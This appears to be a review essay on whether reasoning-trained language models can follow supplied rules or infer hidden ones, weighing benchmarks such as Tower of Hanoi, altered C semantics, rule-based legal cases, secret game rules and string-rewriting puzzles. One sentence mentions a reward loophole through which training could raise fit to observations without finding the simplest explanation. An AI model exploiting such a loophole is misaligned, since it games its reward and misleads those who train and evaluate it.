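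*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a much-discussed paper from Apple, seemed to show that reasoning-trained models can't follow a procedure even when it is in the prompt. The paper used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

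The models had to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode was almost always right with five disks, which take 31 moves, but models began to fail at eight disks, which take 255. Shojaee and colleagues then put the algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt, so the model only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same number of disks. They found the same result on Checker Jumping, in which the player swaps two groups of counters on a line.

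They considered this noteworthy because discovering a solution should take much more computation than executing one. But the models probably didn't have to discover it, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and the prompt may have added nothing to what they had already learned. If the difficulty was in carrying out hundreds of moves without error, supplying the algorithm would make no difference.

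Ordinary error rates account for much of the collapse. On the running totals, R1 completed just over 100 steps without error 80% of the time. The same accuracy per step would give it about a 57% chance of getting all 255 moves right for eight disks, and a 10% chance of getting all 1,023 right for ten. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves before its first error with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with twelve. If every move were equally likely to go wrong, the first error should come at about the same point in both puzzles, so the model was probably doing something different on the larger one.

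Several people who reran the puzzle noticed a possible explanation for this. Goedecke found that beyond eight or nine disks, DeepSeek-R1 stopped working through the moves and looked for a shortcut. In *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, thezvi quoted a replication in which Claude Sonnet, above about seven disks, stated the algorithm and then wrote its solution without reasoning about individual moves. In effect, the model switched to direct mode on the longest problems. Shojaee and colleagues similarly found that models wrote shorter reasoning traces as they approached the point of collapse, despite having plenty of room for longer ones.

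Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the failures to limits on output length. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to solve the puzzle with at most 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen conceded that most models collapsed before nine disks, which the hard limit can't explain, and argued that models cut their lists of moves short because they predicted the full lists would be too long. Some answers included this explanation. Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing, another puzzle in the original paper, included versions with no solution, although this doesn't affect the experiment that supplied the algorithm.

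Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen says there were too few trials for firm statistics. Lawsen took this as evidence that their reasoning was intact. But writing a program is rule articulation, so the result shows that the models had the rule, not that they could apply it over 32,767 moves. Together with the Apple results, it suggests that a reasoning-trained model can have a rule and still fail to carry it out. In this case, however, the rule came from memory rather than from examples.

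*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested the output explanation more directly by rerunning the puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro in stages, so that the model never had to write a long list at once. The model still had trouble at around eight disks, which suggests that output limits were only part of the problem. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for both puzzles and asks for the state of the board after each move as well as the move itself. This could help locate the rest of the problem, because an experimenter can tell whether a model chose the wrong move or updated the board incorrectly.

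### Rules that contradict habit

A model has seen the rules of ordinary Python or a famous puzzle many times in training, so it can get the right answer by doing what it usually does, without consulting the rule in the prompt. To distinguish this from applying the rule, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models programs in a small version of the language C, together with a formal definition of what each symbol does. They then changed the definitions. In one version they swapped meanings, so that + subtracts, − adds, and "less than" means "greater than". In another they replaced the usual symbols with letters from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that the models would rarely have seen.

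The model had to give the final value of every variable. The table shows results on the simplest programs, which were adapted by hand from coding exercises and take a median of 20 steps to run. Each cell gives two percentages because the researchers wrote the definitions in two notations. The first, K, uses fewer, larger rules, while the second, small-step semantics, splits each calculation among very small rules.

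| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, direct | 29 / 25 | 4 / 5 | 12 / 12 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, chain-of-thought prompt | 75 / 77 | 3 / 2 | 56 / 48 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 88 / 89 | 2 / 2 | 58 / 59 |
| QwQ-32B | 98 / 98 | 71 / 7 | 82 / 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 100 | 41 / 63 | 84 / 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 / 100 | 79 / 79 | 94 / 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 99 | 97 / 98 | 94 / 100 |

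The Llama rows compare the same model with and without written steps. Written steps raised accuracy by about 50 points with the usual meanings and about 40 with new symbols, but did not raise it with swapped meanings. This is what one would expect from a model that ignores the new definitions and runs the program in the ordinary way, because writing out the steps would only make it better at executing the wrong rule. Its few correct answers may come from programs in which the swap makes no difference.

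Swapped meanings were much harder than new symbols for nearly every model. Both versions change the definitions, so a model that relied only on the definitions should do equally well on both. But a model has to look at the definition of a new symbol, which it doesn't have to do for a familiar one like the plus sign. Misreading the notation can't explain much of the gap, because most models were nearly perfect when Thimmaiah and colleagues asked them to match single rules with English descriptions, even with the swapped definitions.

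Some kinds of reasoning training seem to help here. The models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's traces scored between 2% and 21% with swapped meanings. The four strongest models, whose training included reinforcement learning, mostly scored between 41% and 98%. The two groups also differ in size, age and maker, so we can't tell from this comparison whether reinforcement learning made the difference. Performance can also depend heavily on notation. QwQ-32B followed the swapped rules on 71% of programs in one notation and on 7% in the other, although both define the same behaviour.

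Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect scores fell on harder programs. On randomly generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, it scored 69% in both notations when the operators had their usual meanings, and 26% or 39%, depending on the notation, when the meanings were swapped. So the model still tended to read + as addition when it had more to keep track of.

Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked for a complete record of the run on the simple programs, including the name of every rule used and the values after each statement. Gemini 2.5 Pro again scored highest, at 35%. In Sun and colleagues' program-tracing test, o1 and R1 scored over 90% on logs several times longer, but those logs recorded only line numbers and values, and the prompt showed four examples from the same program. A model may therefore reliably reach the right result without being able to name the rules that lead to it.

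### Rules in ordinary language

Laws and expense policies contain exceptions and priorities, but rarely an order in which to apply them. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built *HOLogicBench*, a set of 1,379 cases based on simplified criminal law, invented regulations and a Chinese university's reimbursement rules. They also wrote each set of rules in formal logic so that a proof program could establish the right answer. The 16 model configurations averaged 54%, and the best model, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 66%.

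The cases call for five operations on rules:

- **Relation:** deciding which of two rules takes priority, as when an emergency order overrides a local regulation
- **Transformation:** working out what a rule says after an exception has modified it
- **Composition:** combining rules, as when an expense must satisfy both the university and the funder
- **Selection:** using the circumstances, such as a person's job, to decide which rule applies
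- **Quantification:** checking whether every rule in a set meets some condition

Wu and colleagues compared thinking with direct answering in three models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 each have both modes, while Qwen3-30B has a separately trained version for each.

| | Relation | Transformation | Composition | Selection | Quantification | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 268 | 265 | 1,015 | 998 | 300 | 1,379 |
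| Rules used per case | 7.4 | 12.0 | 25.1 | 25.7 | 7.9 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gain from thinking (points) | −7.1 | −9.4 | +3.0 | +2.2 | −6.7 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, gain (points) | −1.5 | −0.4 | +10.8 | +10.2 | −1.0 | +7.9 |
| MiniMax-M3, gain (points) | −1.5 | +3.8 | +15.7 | +15.8 | −1.3 | +11.6 |

Thinking helped most with composing and selecting rules, and otherwise it did little or made things worse. At least 634 cases involve both operations, so these may not be two separate gains. These cases are also by far the longest, with about 25 rules each. Thinking may help more when there is more to work through, whatever the operation, which would agree with the results on programs and sums. The direct-mode models also did worst on these cases, which left the most room for improvement.

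Most of the losses are small. A 1.5-point drop on relation is four cases out of 268. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 19 to 25 cases on each of the three shorter categories, which is harder to dismiss. In a sample of 52 pairs of answers, Wu and colleagues found that thinking improved arithmetic and the use of conditions but could also lead a model to add assumptions the case didn't support or misapply an exception. Interpreting an exception takes judgement, and a longer trace gives a model more chances to abandon the plain reading.

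The overall gains are far smaller than on the running totals. One reason is that the prompt told models in both modes to explain their answers step by step, so the comparison measures only what a reasoning trace adds to an ordinary written explanation.

Thinking also has a benefit that accuracy alone doesn't show. In a separate test on 250 cases, Wu and colleagues made two variants of each case by changing one fact. One change altered the correct answer and the other didn't. Thinking raised MiniMax-M3's accuracy on the original cases only from 56.4% to 58.4%, but it raised the share of cases on which the model got all three versions right from 38.0% to 47.6%. When the model got the original case right, it responded correctly to the change that altered the answer 87% of the time with thinking and 76% without. So without thinking, some of the model's correct answers did not depend on the facts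 in the way the rules require, and thinking reduced the number of such answers.

Models given the rule can still reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Wu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, examine 320 answers from four models, and people reviewed 64 of them. Of the 80 correct answers in the sample, 12 (15%) rested on faulty reasoning. The sample contained equal numbers of answers from each kind of operation, so this percentage is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But a test that gives the rule and marks only the answer will count some misapplied rules as successes.

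With a real rulebook, a model must also find the relevant rule among many others. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, invented millions of odd rules, such as one that says a person who enters a forest catches fire, so that common sense would not help. Three models, including GPT-5.1, answered between 74% and 90% of questions correctly when the prompt contained only the necessary rules. Accuracy fell when those rules were mixed with 100 others and fell further with 1,000. With 1,000 rules in ordinary English, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 80% of the questions that needed one rule and 47% of those in which one rule's result triggered the next.

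*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that are closer to real work. Each of its 240 tasks gives a model a folder of files, such as salary records or server logs, and a question that published rules can settle. The model can search the files and run code. In two of the test conditions, it has to answer the question. In Rule Deduction, it receives the relevant rules and the connections between them, which experts have checked. In End-to-End, it receives the original rule documents and has to find the relevant rules itself. Finding a written rule is search, not induction, so the difference between the two conditions does not measure an induction–application gap.

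The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 60.4 out of 100 with the rules and 55.3 without them. These scores are lower than its accuracy because the researchers multiplied each correct answer by a mark for its reasoning quality. Both scores are averages, and results varied very widely between subjects.

| GPT-6.1-Sol's score | Rules per task | Rules supplied | Rules to be found |
|---|---|---|---|
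| Tax | 12.2 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| Games | 5.6 | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Software policy | 7.7 | 68.0 | 59.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 7.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Procurement | 8.7 | 43.1 | 26.9 |
| PostgreSQL, a database system | 13.9 | 25.2 | 25.5 |

The number of rules does not explain these differences, since tax and PostgreSQL tasks both involve many. Tax rules are mostly formulas, which a model can turn into code and run, and this may be why it did so well on them. If so, the code did much of the rule application, as Python did for GPT-4 in 2023. In the other subjects, a model has to decide whether a condition holds or whether an earlier event has changed the situation. In one game scenario, Qwen3.8-Flash found the rule for a protective ward but kept treating the ward as active after it was used up, while GPT-6.1-Sol tracked it correctly.

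Even with the rules supplied, a model can answer a *RuleTrek* question wrongly because it overlooked a fact in one of the files, so the test does not isolate rule application as cleanly as the program-tracing experiments do. *RuleTrek* also does not compare thinking and direct modes. Scores with the rules supplied did improve across generations, from 35.3 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 50.1 for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, though training, size and skill with tools all changed between the two models.

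### How far application has improved

The improvement is largest for long, exact procedures whose symbols have their usual meanings. On running totals, the error rate per step fell from over 5% for DeepSeek-V3 in direct mode to about 0.01% for GPT-5. The best reasoning-trained models could largely follow rules that contradict habit in short programs, but not in long ones. On laws and policies, thinking raised scores by 1 to 12 points, but they remained well short of reliable. Making fewer slips helps less there because many errors concern which rule applies or how far an exception extends.

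The MiniSCAN puzzles that made the gap famous belong with the exact procedures, and because their words are made up, there is little habit to overcome. If translating a phrase takes ten steps and all of GPT-4's errors came from misapplying its grammar, its 67.6% accuracy per item corresponds to about 96% per step. At 99.8% per step, roughly R1's rate on the running totals, a model with the right grammar would translate 98% of phrases correctly and complete about 82% of the ten-item tasks on which GPT-4 scored zero. Better application alone would therefore close most of the gap reported in 2023 on this kind of rule.

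## Experiments that hide the rule

A model that sees only examples has to find the rule before it can use it. Some experiments ask the model to state the rule and then grade the statement, which tests induction and articulation together. Others grade only the model's answer on a new case, which the model may get right without finding a general rule. Reasoning-trained models have done better than ordinary models in some of these experiments and much worse in others.

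### Secret rules in familiar games

Jin and colleagues devised their theory of harmful reasoning to explain one of these losses. They tested eight models on chess, Texas Hold'em poker, a dice game and blackjack. Each game mixed normal rules, which resemble the usual ones, with special rules the researchers invented. In chess, one normal rule is that a piece moves any number of squares diagonally, while one special rule is that it moves any number of squares in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. In the dice game, a special rule is that any roll with a prime total beats all the others.

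The models read a transcript of play and had to state the rules in plain English. They did not go on to play, so the test did not measure rule application. Each of the 225 chess games had eight kinds of piece, four with normal rules and four with special ones, and each piece appeared at least three times.

Most models stated over 90% of the normal rules correctly. On the first special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while their reasoning-trained counterparts, o3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, scored under 25%. Each chess rule appeared in 150 games, so chance can't explain a gap this large. Reasoning-trained models also did worse on special rules in the other three types of game. The dice and blackjack results are less reliable, because each rule appeared in only 18 games and a single answer moves the score by more than five points.

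Some of the gap may come from differences other than reasoning training. The "R1" in this study has 32 billion parameters, so it must be one of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's traces, and the researchers compared it with the full-size DeepSeek-V3. QwQ-32B and Grok-3-Mini were also small models compared with larger ones, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2. The o3 result is harder to dismiss because o3 was among the strongest models of its time, although it too differs from GPT-4o in more than reasoning training.

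The grading is another weak point. GPT-4o graded every model's answers, including its own, by a majority of three verdicts on whether the stated rule meant the same as the real one. It compared the rules' wording rather than their effects. For example, one special blackjack rule makes a hand lose if it contains a pair of different suits. GPT-4o rejected the answer "a hand with a pair loses" because it left out the suits. But two cards of the same rank in a single deck always have different suits, so the rejected answer was close to right unless the game used several decks. Running both rules on a few thousand hands would have been a better test.

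The chess transcripts may also fail to single out the intended rule, because they record where a move starts and ends but not the path. In a sample entry, a piece goes from m14 to o13, two columns across and one row down. This fits both the normal rule for an L-shaped move like a knight's and the special rule "move in a straight line, then one square diagonally", if the piece moved one square across before the diagonal step. A longer move would distinguish the two rules, but a piece with only three moves may never make one. A model that considers many candidates could choose a rule that fits just as well and still be marked wrong. The prompt made this worse by forbidding the model to express uncertainty.

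Two annotators read the failed reasoning traces of three models and classified the errors. The most common type was "math overuse", or applying arithmetic to things like card suits or chess pieces, which made up 40% to 61% of the errors in each game. The label is odd for the dice game, where all four special rules depend on arithmetic, such as whether the total is prime or one die differs from a pair by exactly one. Trying arithmetic was sensible there, and the models' mistake was to settle on the wrong formula.

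Jin and colleagues then tried three changes to the prompt: a template for listing the relevant objects, proposing rules and checking them against the cases; worked examples of reasoning without unnecessary arithmetic; and a limit of 1,000 tokens to discourage long traces. Using all three together raised accuracy on the first three special rules by 20–40% in chess and dice, and made the reasoning-trained models more accurate than the ordinary ones in most games. The ordinary models apparently had no such help, and worked examples can hint at the kind of rule to look for. Still, a prompt can't give a model an ability it lacks, so at least part of the original deficit must have come from how these models reasoned by default.

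### Rules for rewriting strings

*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles that avoid the problems with marking and identifiability. In each puzzle, a function rewrites strings of letters using rules such as "a becomes b when it comes right after b". A rule can depend on the letter being rewritten and the k − 1 letters before it (three letters when k = 4). The prompt gives k, the alphabet and the type of function, and includes enough examples to determine the function uniquely. The model writes a list of rules, and a program compares it with the shortest correct list and runs it on the examples.

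The table covers puzzles with four letters and three rules. Each model's row shows the percentage of the true rules that the model found, followed by the percentage of puzzles in which its rules reproduced every example. Each pair of figures comes from only ten puzzles.

| | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt (approximate) | 40 | 170 | 680 |
| Ways to choose where the three rules apply | 560 | 41,664 | 2.8 million |
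| GPT-4o | 57 / 0 | 33 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77 / 40 | 50 / 10 | 13 / 0 |
| o1-mini | 93 / 80 | 47 / 10 | 37 / 0 |
| o3-mini | 97 / 90 | 93 / 80 | 73 / 10 |

The reasoning-trained models did better here, o3-mini by a wide margin. But with five letters, four or five rules, and a k of 4 or 5, o3-mini found between 10% and 58% of the rules and almost never found all of them.

According to the paper's subtitle, language models "fail in the simplest complexity class". These functions are simple because an efficient algorithm can learn them, but that doesn't make them easy to work out by reading 680 lines of examples. The algorithm's existence also suggests why reasoning helped. For the puzzles in the table, a solver can find the rules mechanically by comparing each string's output with the output of the same string without its last letter. If "b" stays "b" and "ba" becomes "bb", then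 "a" turns into "b" after "b". Repeating this for every string uncovers every rule. Reasoning training helps most with long, exact procedures like this one. A model has no such procedure for finding a special chess rule and has to think of the rule itself. This difference may explain why the two studies disagree, although Hua and colleagues do not report whether o3-mini used this procedure.

Other results fit the idea that the models struggled to keep track of many examples. Adding new examples steeply reduced the share of puzzles in which the rules reproduced every example, even though more examples should not make a puzzle harder. Repeating the old examples to make the prompt equally long reduced that share much less. When a model missed a rule, it had usually missed the whole pattern rather than identified the right letters and got the change wrong.

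The overall scores depend on how the settings are weighted. On a leaderboard of 1,080 harder puzzles, o3-mini's rules reproduced every example in 5.7% of cases when each setting was weighted in proportion to its number of possible contexts, which makes k = 4 dominate. With logarithmic weights, the figure was 33.9%. Imitating R1's traces raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of rules found from 8.7% to 23.2% with logarithmic weights, but lowered it from 6.6% to 3.8% with the original proportional weights.

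### Fitting the examples without finding the rule

A hypothesis can explain every example and still miss the general rule. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) builds a test around this distinction. Suppose Amy, Sally and Polly are cats and all three are cute. The hypothesis "All cats are cute" explains all three facts. A model could also list "Amy is cute", "Sally is cute" and "Polly is cute" as separate hypotheses, but these only restate the facts.

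The puzzles use invented categories, such as "wumpus", arranged in a family tree. The researchers delete some facts from the tree, and the model has to propose hypotheses that account for a set of observations. Weak accuracy requires only that the hypotheses explain everything. Strong accuracy requires them to match the deleted facts, which are the simplest explanation. A quality score measures how economical a successful explanation is:

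quality = (average uses of each proposed hypothesis) ÷ (average uses of each deleted fact)

A "use" is one appearance of a fact or hypothesis in the proof of an observation. In the paper's example, three deleted facts are each used three times, so they average 3 uses. A model that proposes five narrower hypotheses with ten uses in total averages 2, so its quality is 2/3. If its hypotheses leave any observation unexplained, the score is zero.

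With one deleted fact and a tree one level deep, every model scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. When the puzzles had several deleted facts, most models fell from above 80% to below 50% as the tree grew from one level to two. The average number of deleted facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5, so the structure of the tree caused much of the difficulty. Typical errors included reversing a relation ("all mammals are cats"), adding hypotheses that a broader one already covered, and repeating an observation as if it were an explanation.

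Sun and Saparov later added o3 and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026. Both beat the older Llama3-70B on all three measures, but the models also differ in size and age, so reasoning training may not account for the whole gain. On shallow trees, the newer models' explanations often covered nearly every observation. They matched the simplest explanation noticeably less often, and this measure, called strong accuracy, fell faster as the trees grew deeper. Sun and Saparov describe the benefit of reasoning techniques as moderate.

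A reward for merely fitting the observations could raise weak accuracy without raising strong accuracy, as with the loophole that Helff and colleagues found. Fine-tuning the small model Qwen3-4B directly on puzzles solved with the simplest explanations raised its strong accuracy by 11 points on one-level trees, but by only 1.5 points on four-level trees.

### When the model chooses the examples

Scientists usually have to choose what to test next, and a poor choice can hide the rule from them. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and let them test other triples. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Someone who suspects "each number is two more than the last" and tests 8-10-12 will hear "yes" and learn little. Testing 1-2-3 would show that the guess is too narrow. Only six people were right the first time they announced a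 rule, and they had run far more tests that went against their own guesses than the others had.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a version of this game. Each game starts with a triple that fits four plausible rules. For example, (−9, 55, −71) fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of three". The model guesses the rule, tests a triple, is told whether it fits the hidden rule, and guesses again, for up to 45 turns. It succeeds if any of its guesses is right. The table shows three models that can run in both modes. A test "against the guess" is a triple that breaks the rule the model has just proposed.

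| | Games solved, direct | Games solved, thinking | Tests against the guess, direct | Tests against the guess, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 42% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 33% | 12% |

Thinking mode solved more games even though a smaller share of its tests went against the guess, so it must have made better use of the answers it received. GPT-4o lacked this ability. It solved 11% of the games, always with its first guess, before it had tested anything, and dozens of further tests didn't help it solve any others. The Qwen3 models in thinking mode took 7 to 11 turns on average to find the right rule.

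The fall in tests against the guess may partly reflect better rule application rather than stronger confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes. The measure counts every triple that breaks the guess, whether or not the model meant it to. If a model in direct mode guesses "all odd" and then proposes a triple with an even number by mistake, that triple counts as an attempt at falsification. Thinking reduces such mistakes, so it would lower the count even if the model's strategy stayed the same.

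Testing cases that fit a guess is sometimes useful, because it can prove the guess wrong if the hidden rule is narrower. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, for which it is more useful to test cases that don't fit the guess. Models that ran more of these tests tended to solve more games. The most successful model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 73% of games, and about 40% of its tests used cases that didn't fit its guess.

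Two prompts borrowed from psychology raised success in the six thinking configurations from 42% to 56%, averaged over both prompts. *Think-in-Opposites* tells the model to take a property of its last triple and test the opposite. *Dual-Goal* tells it to find two rules, one for triples labelled DAX and one for all the rest, labelled MED, so that a triple outside one rule becomes an example of the other. In direct mode, *Think-in-Opposites* raised success from about 19% to 25%, and *Dual-Goal* lowered it to 13%.

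Jhaveri and colleagues also trained this behaviour into the models by collecting the tests that one model chose under the *Think-in-Opposites* prompt and training another to choose similar tests without it. When Qwen3-8B learned from Qwen3-32B in this way, its success rate almost tripled, so much of the deficit was a habit that training could change. Some of the benefit carried over to mathematics. After training on its own prompted tests, Qwen3-8B solved 60% of the problems in a 2025 competition within five retries, compared with 33% before.

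Thinking helped some models and hurt others in the Blicket test, a task that psychologists designed for children. The player has to work out which objects switch on a machine and whether the machine needs one of them or all of them. Thinking raised success from 11% to 32% for Qwen3-8B and from 25% to 50% for Qwen3-14B, but lowered it from 64% to 57% for Qwen3-32B. Llama-3.3-70B solved 78% of these games, while the version that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces solved 41%. In the number game, the same training raised the model's score from 21% to 35%.

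### Learning a grammar without stating it

One of the largest reported losses from reasoning comes from an experiment in which models were never asked for a rule. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on tasks that people do worse when they think aloud. One task uses an artificial grammar, a small network of points joined by arrows that are each labeled with a letter. Following the arrows spells a valid string. The model sees 15 valid strings and has to say whether a new string is valid. Invalid strings differ from valid ones by a single letter.

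On 440 of these problems, GPT-4o was right 94.0% of the time when answering directly, while o1-preview was right 57.7% of the time, only a little better than guessing. The study became known for this 36.3-point gap. But GPT-4o scored 62.5% when prompted to reason step by step, apparently on the same problems. Almost all of the loss therefore appeared when a model wrote out its reasoning, whether or not it had been trained to do so. The sample also seems to have favored GPT-4o's direct answers, since on the full set of 4,400 problems it scored 87.5% directly and 64.4% with step-by-step reasoning.

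Most other models' scores fell much less. Step-by-step prompting lowered Claude 3 Opus's score by 8 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 6, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 2, a difference that could be due to chance. None of these models had scored above 71% when answering directly, so their scores had less room to fall than GPT-4o's, which was unusually high without step-by-step prompting.

People can also recognise valid strings without being able to say what makes them valid, and in some studies, telling them to look for rules made them worse at it. A model that answers directly may do something similar, responding to how well each group of letters matches the examples. Written reasoning replaces that impression with an explicit rule, and a rule based on 15 strings is easy to get wrong. But nobody asked o1-preview to state its grammar, so its low score could come from inferring the wrong grammar,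 applying it badly, or both.

A second task shows more clearly how looking for a rule can hurt performance. The model learns to sort ten vehicles into two groups over repeated passes through the list. It gets feedback after each answer, which puts the correct answers in its context, so it does not need a rule. One feature predicts the group 80% of the time, while the licence plate identifies each vehicle exactly. Answering directly, GPT-4o learned the whole list in 2.9 passes on average. When it reasoned first, it needed 12.5 passes and often never learned the whole list. Its accuracy stuck at about eight vehicles out of ten, the score it would get by following the 80% rule and ignoring the exceptions. Telling it to match licence plates brought its performance back to the level of direct answering.

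### Right answers from wrong rules

In *The Curse of CoT* (2025), Zheng, Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect more broadly, giving 16 ordinary models puzzles from nine collections, including List Functions, MiniSCAN and several sets of coloured grids. Direct answering beat chain-of-thought prompting by 5.1 points on average, and more elaborate reasoning prompts by 8 to 10 points. The gap was widest on grids and other symbolic puzzles. It also grew with the number of examples on the two collections where the researchers could vary that number.

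One cause was that written reasoning puts hundreds of words between the examples and the answer, which may weaken the examples' influence. To test this, the researchers had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler grew longer. Placing a model's own reasoning before the examples, so that nothing separated them from the answer, recovered much but not all of the lost accuracy. On two collections, the filler did less harm than the reasoning had, so the content of the reasoning must have hurt accuracy as well.

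The researchers then tested induction and application separately on List Functions and MiniSCAN. Six models had to state the rule behind the examples in one test and apply the correct rule, which they were given, in the other. The models were consistently better at applying rules than at finding them, the opposite of what Qiu and colleagues reported for GPT-4 on MiniSCAN. The two studies used different models, and GPT-4 also received feedback from a program on its grammars.

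On MiniSCAN, the models both found the rule and applied it correctly in 5.3% of cases, yet their answers with chain-of-thought prompting were right 16.7% of the time. About two thirds of the right answers seem to have come from some other process. Zheng and colleagues call this implicit reasoning, in which the model picks up the pattern without putting it into words, as it does when it answers directly. They compared cases where the stated rule was wrong but the model's direct answer to the same question was right with cases where the explicit steps worked but the direct answer was wrong. The first kind was 7.5 times as common on List Functions and 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN.

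These ratios probably exaggerate the role of implicit reasoning, because a model that faithfully follows a wrong rule is also counted in the first group whenever that rule happens to give the right output. Measuring how often this happens would show how large the effect is.

The main experiment left out reasoning-trained models because they could not answer directly. A smaller experiment tested three of them on MiniARC, which uses small grids; COGS, which involves translating English sentences into logical notation; and RAVEN, an intelligence test converted from pictures into numbers and symbols.

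| Accuracy (%) | MiniARC | COGS | RAVEN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, direct | 23.5 | 20.4 | 23.7 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct | 24.8 | 36.0 | 24.3 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 27.5 | 30.8 | 21.1 | 26.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 18.7 | 13.0 | 8.8 | 13.5 |
| o1-mini | 30.2 | 10.6 | 15.3 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9 | 24.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |

The fairest comparison is between V3 and R1, which share a base model. Their averages are almost equal, although R1 used about 13 times as many tokens by the study's weighted count. But R1 scored 6.5 points higher on RAVEN and 6.8 points lower on COGS, so reasoning training changed which puzzles the model could solve while barely changing its average. The two weaker reasoning-trained models are also smaller than most of the others compared, so their low averages are weaker evidence about reasoning.

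### Being made to state a rule first

A model can think at length without committing to a rule. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations*, tested what happens when it has to commit. Their benchmark, SIRBench-V1, has three tasks about DNA and four about chemistry. In one DNA task, the model has to translate DNA into a protein sequence. Cells do this with a fixed table that assigns each group of three DNA letters to a building block of the protein. The researchers scrambled the table so that the model couldn't rely on memory and had to work out the new table from examples.

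They compared four approaches: answering directly, stating a hypothesis and then applying it, applying five hypotheses and taking a majority vote over the answers, and Qiu and colleagues' method of revising the best of five hypotheses over several rounds.

| Average score | Direct answer | States a rule, then applies it | Votes over five rules | Revises the best of several rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
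| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.5 | 26.0 | 28.4 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.4 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 39.1 |

Having to state a rule lowered every model's score. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its thinking mode on throughout, so its 5-point loss came from having to state the rule, not from thinking. In a similar experiment on lists by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o lost 20 points. Voting recovered part of the loss for all three models. Revising the rules returned the two ordinary models to about their original scores but did little for Gemini.

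The averages need careful interpretation because more than half of Gemini's loss came from a single task, predicting the product of a chemical reaction, which had only 30 questions. The chemistry tasks are also poor tests of induction, since a model can't learn how to name molecules from five examples and has to rely on what it learned in training. The scrambled DNA tables are a better test, and Gemini still did worse on them when it stated a hypothesis first. It scored 23.3 at reconstructing the table that way, compared with 32.1 when it answered directly. On the real genetic code, which it could recall from training, it scored 87.1.

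Lin and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, which scored 17.0 overall with thinking on and 20.0 with it off. Thinking raised all four chemistry scores but lowered all three DNA scores, in one case from 27.2 to 3.2. On the DNA tasks, the model often reached its output limit of about 32,000 tokens before it finished reasoning, which explains more of the overall drop than failure to find rules does.

### Which of these losses newer models still show

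Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. The newest reasoning-trained model was o1-preview in the grammar experiment, o3 in the game experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the number game. Scores in this area can change quickly. In Hua and colleagues' puzzles with k = 3, o1-mini produced rules that reproduced every example in 10% of cases, while its successor, o3-mini, did so in 80%. The near-chance result on artificial grammars comes from one preview model, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

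The gap between finding an explanation that fits and finding the simplest one has lasted longer. It was still present in GPT-5.4, even though that model scored well above the older Llama on both measures. Longer reasoning alone may not remove the gap, because checking a complicated hypothesis against the observations will only show that it fits. To reject it, the model also has to look for a simpler one.

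## Experiments that test both steps on the same problems

Testing both steps on the same problems shows more clearly which is harder for a model than comparing its scores on tracing programs and discovering secret chess rules, which differ in many other ways. Researchers have tested both steps on altered arithmetic, maths students' mistakes and an adventure game, with differing results. In the arithmetic, an older model could apply rules that it could not find, while a reasoning-trained one could do both. With the students' mistakes, most models did worse when given the rule than when shown one example of it. In the game, one model often identified what to do but failed to do it.

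### Altered arithmetic

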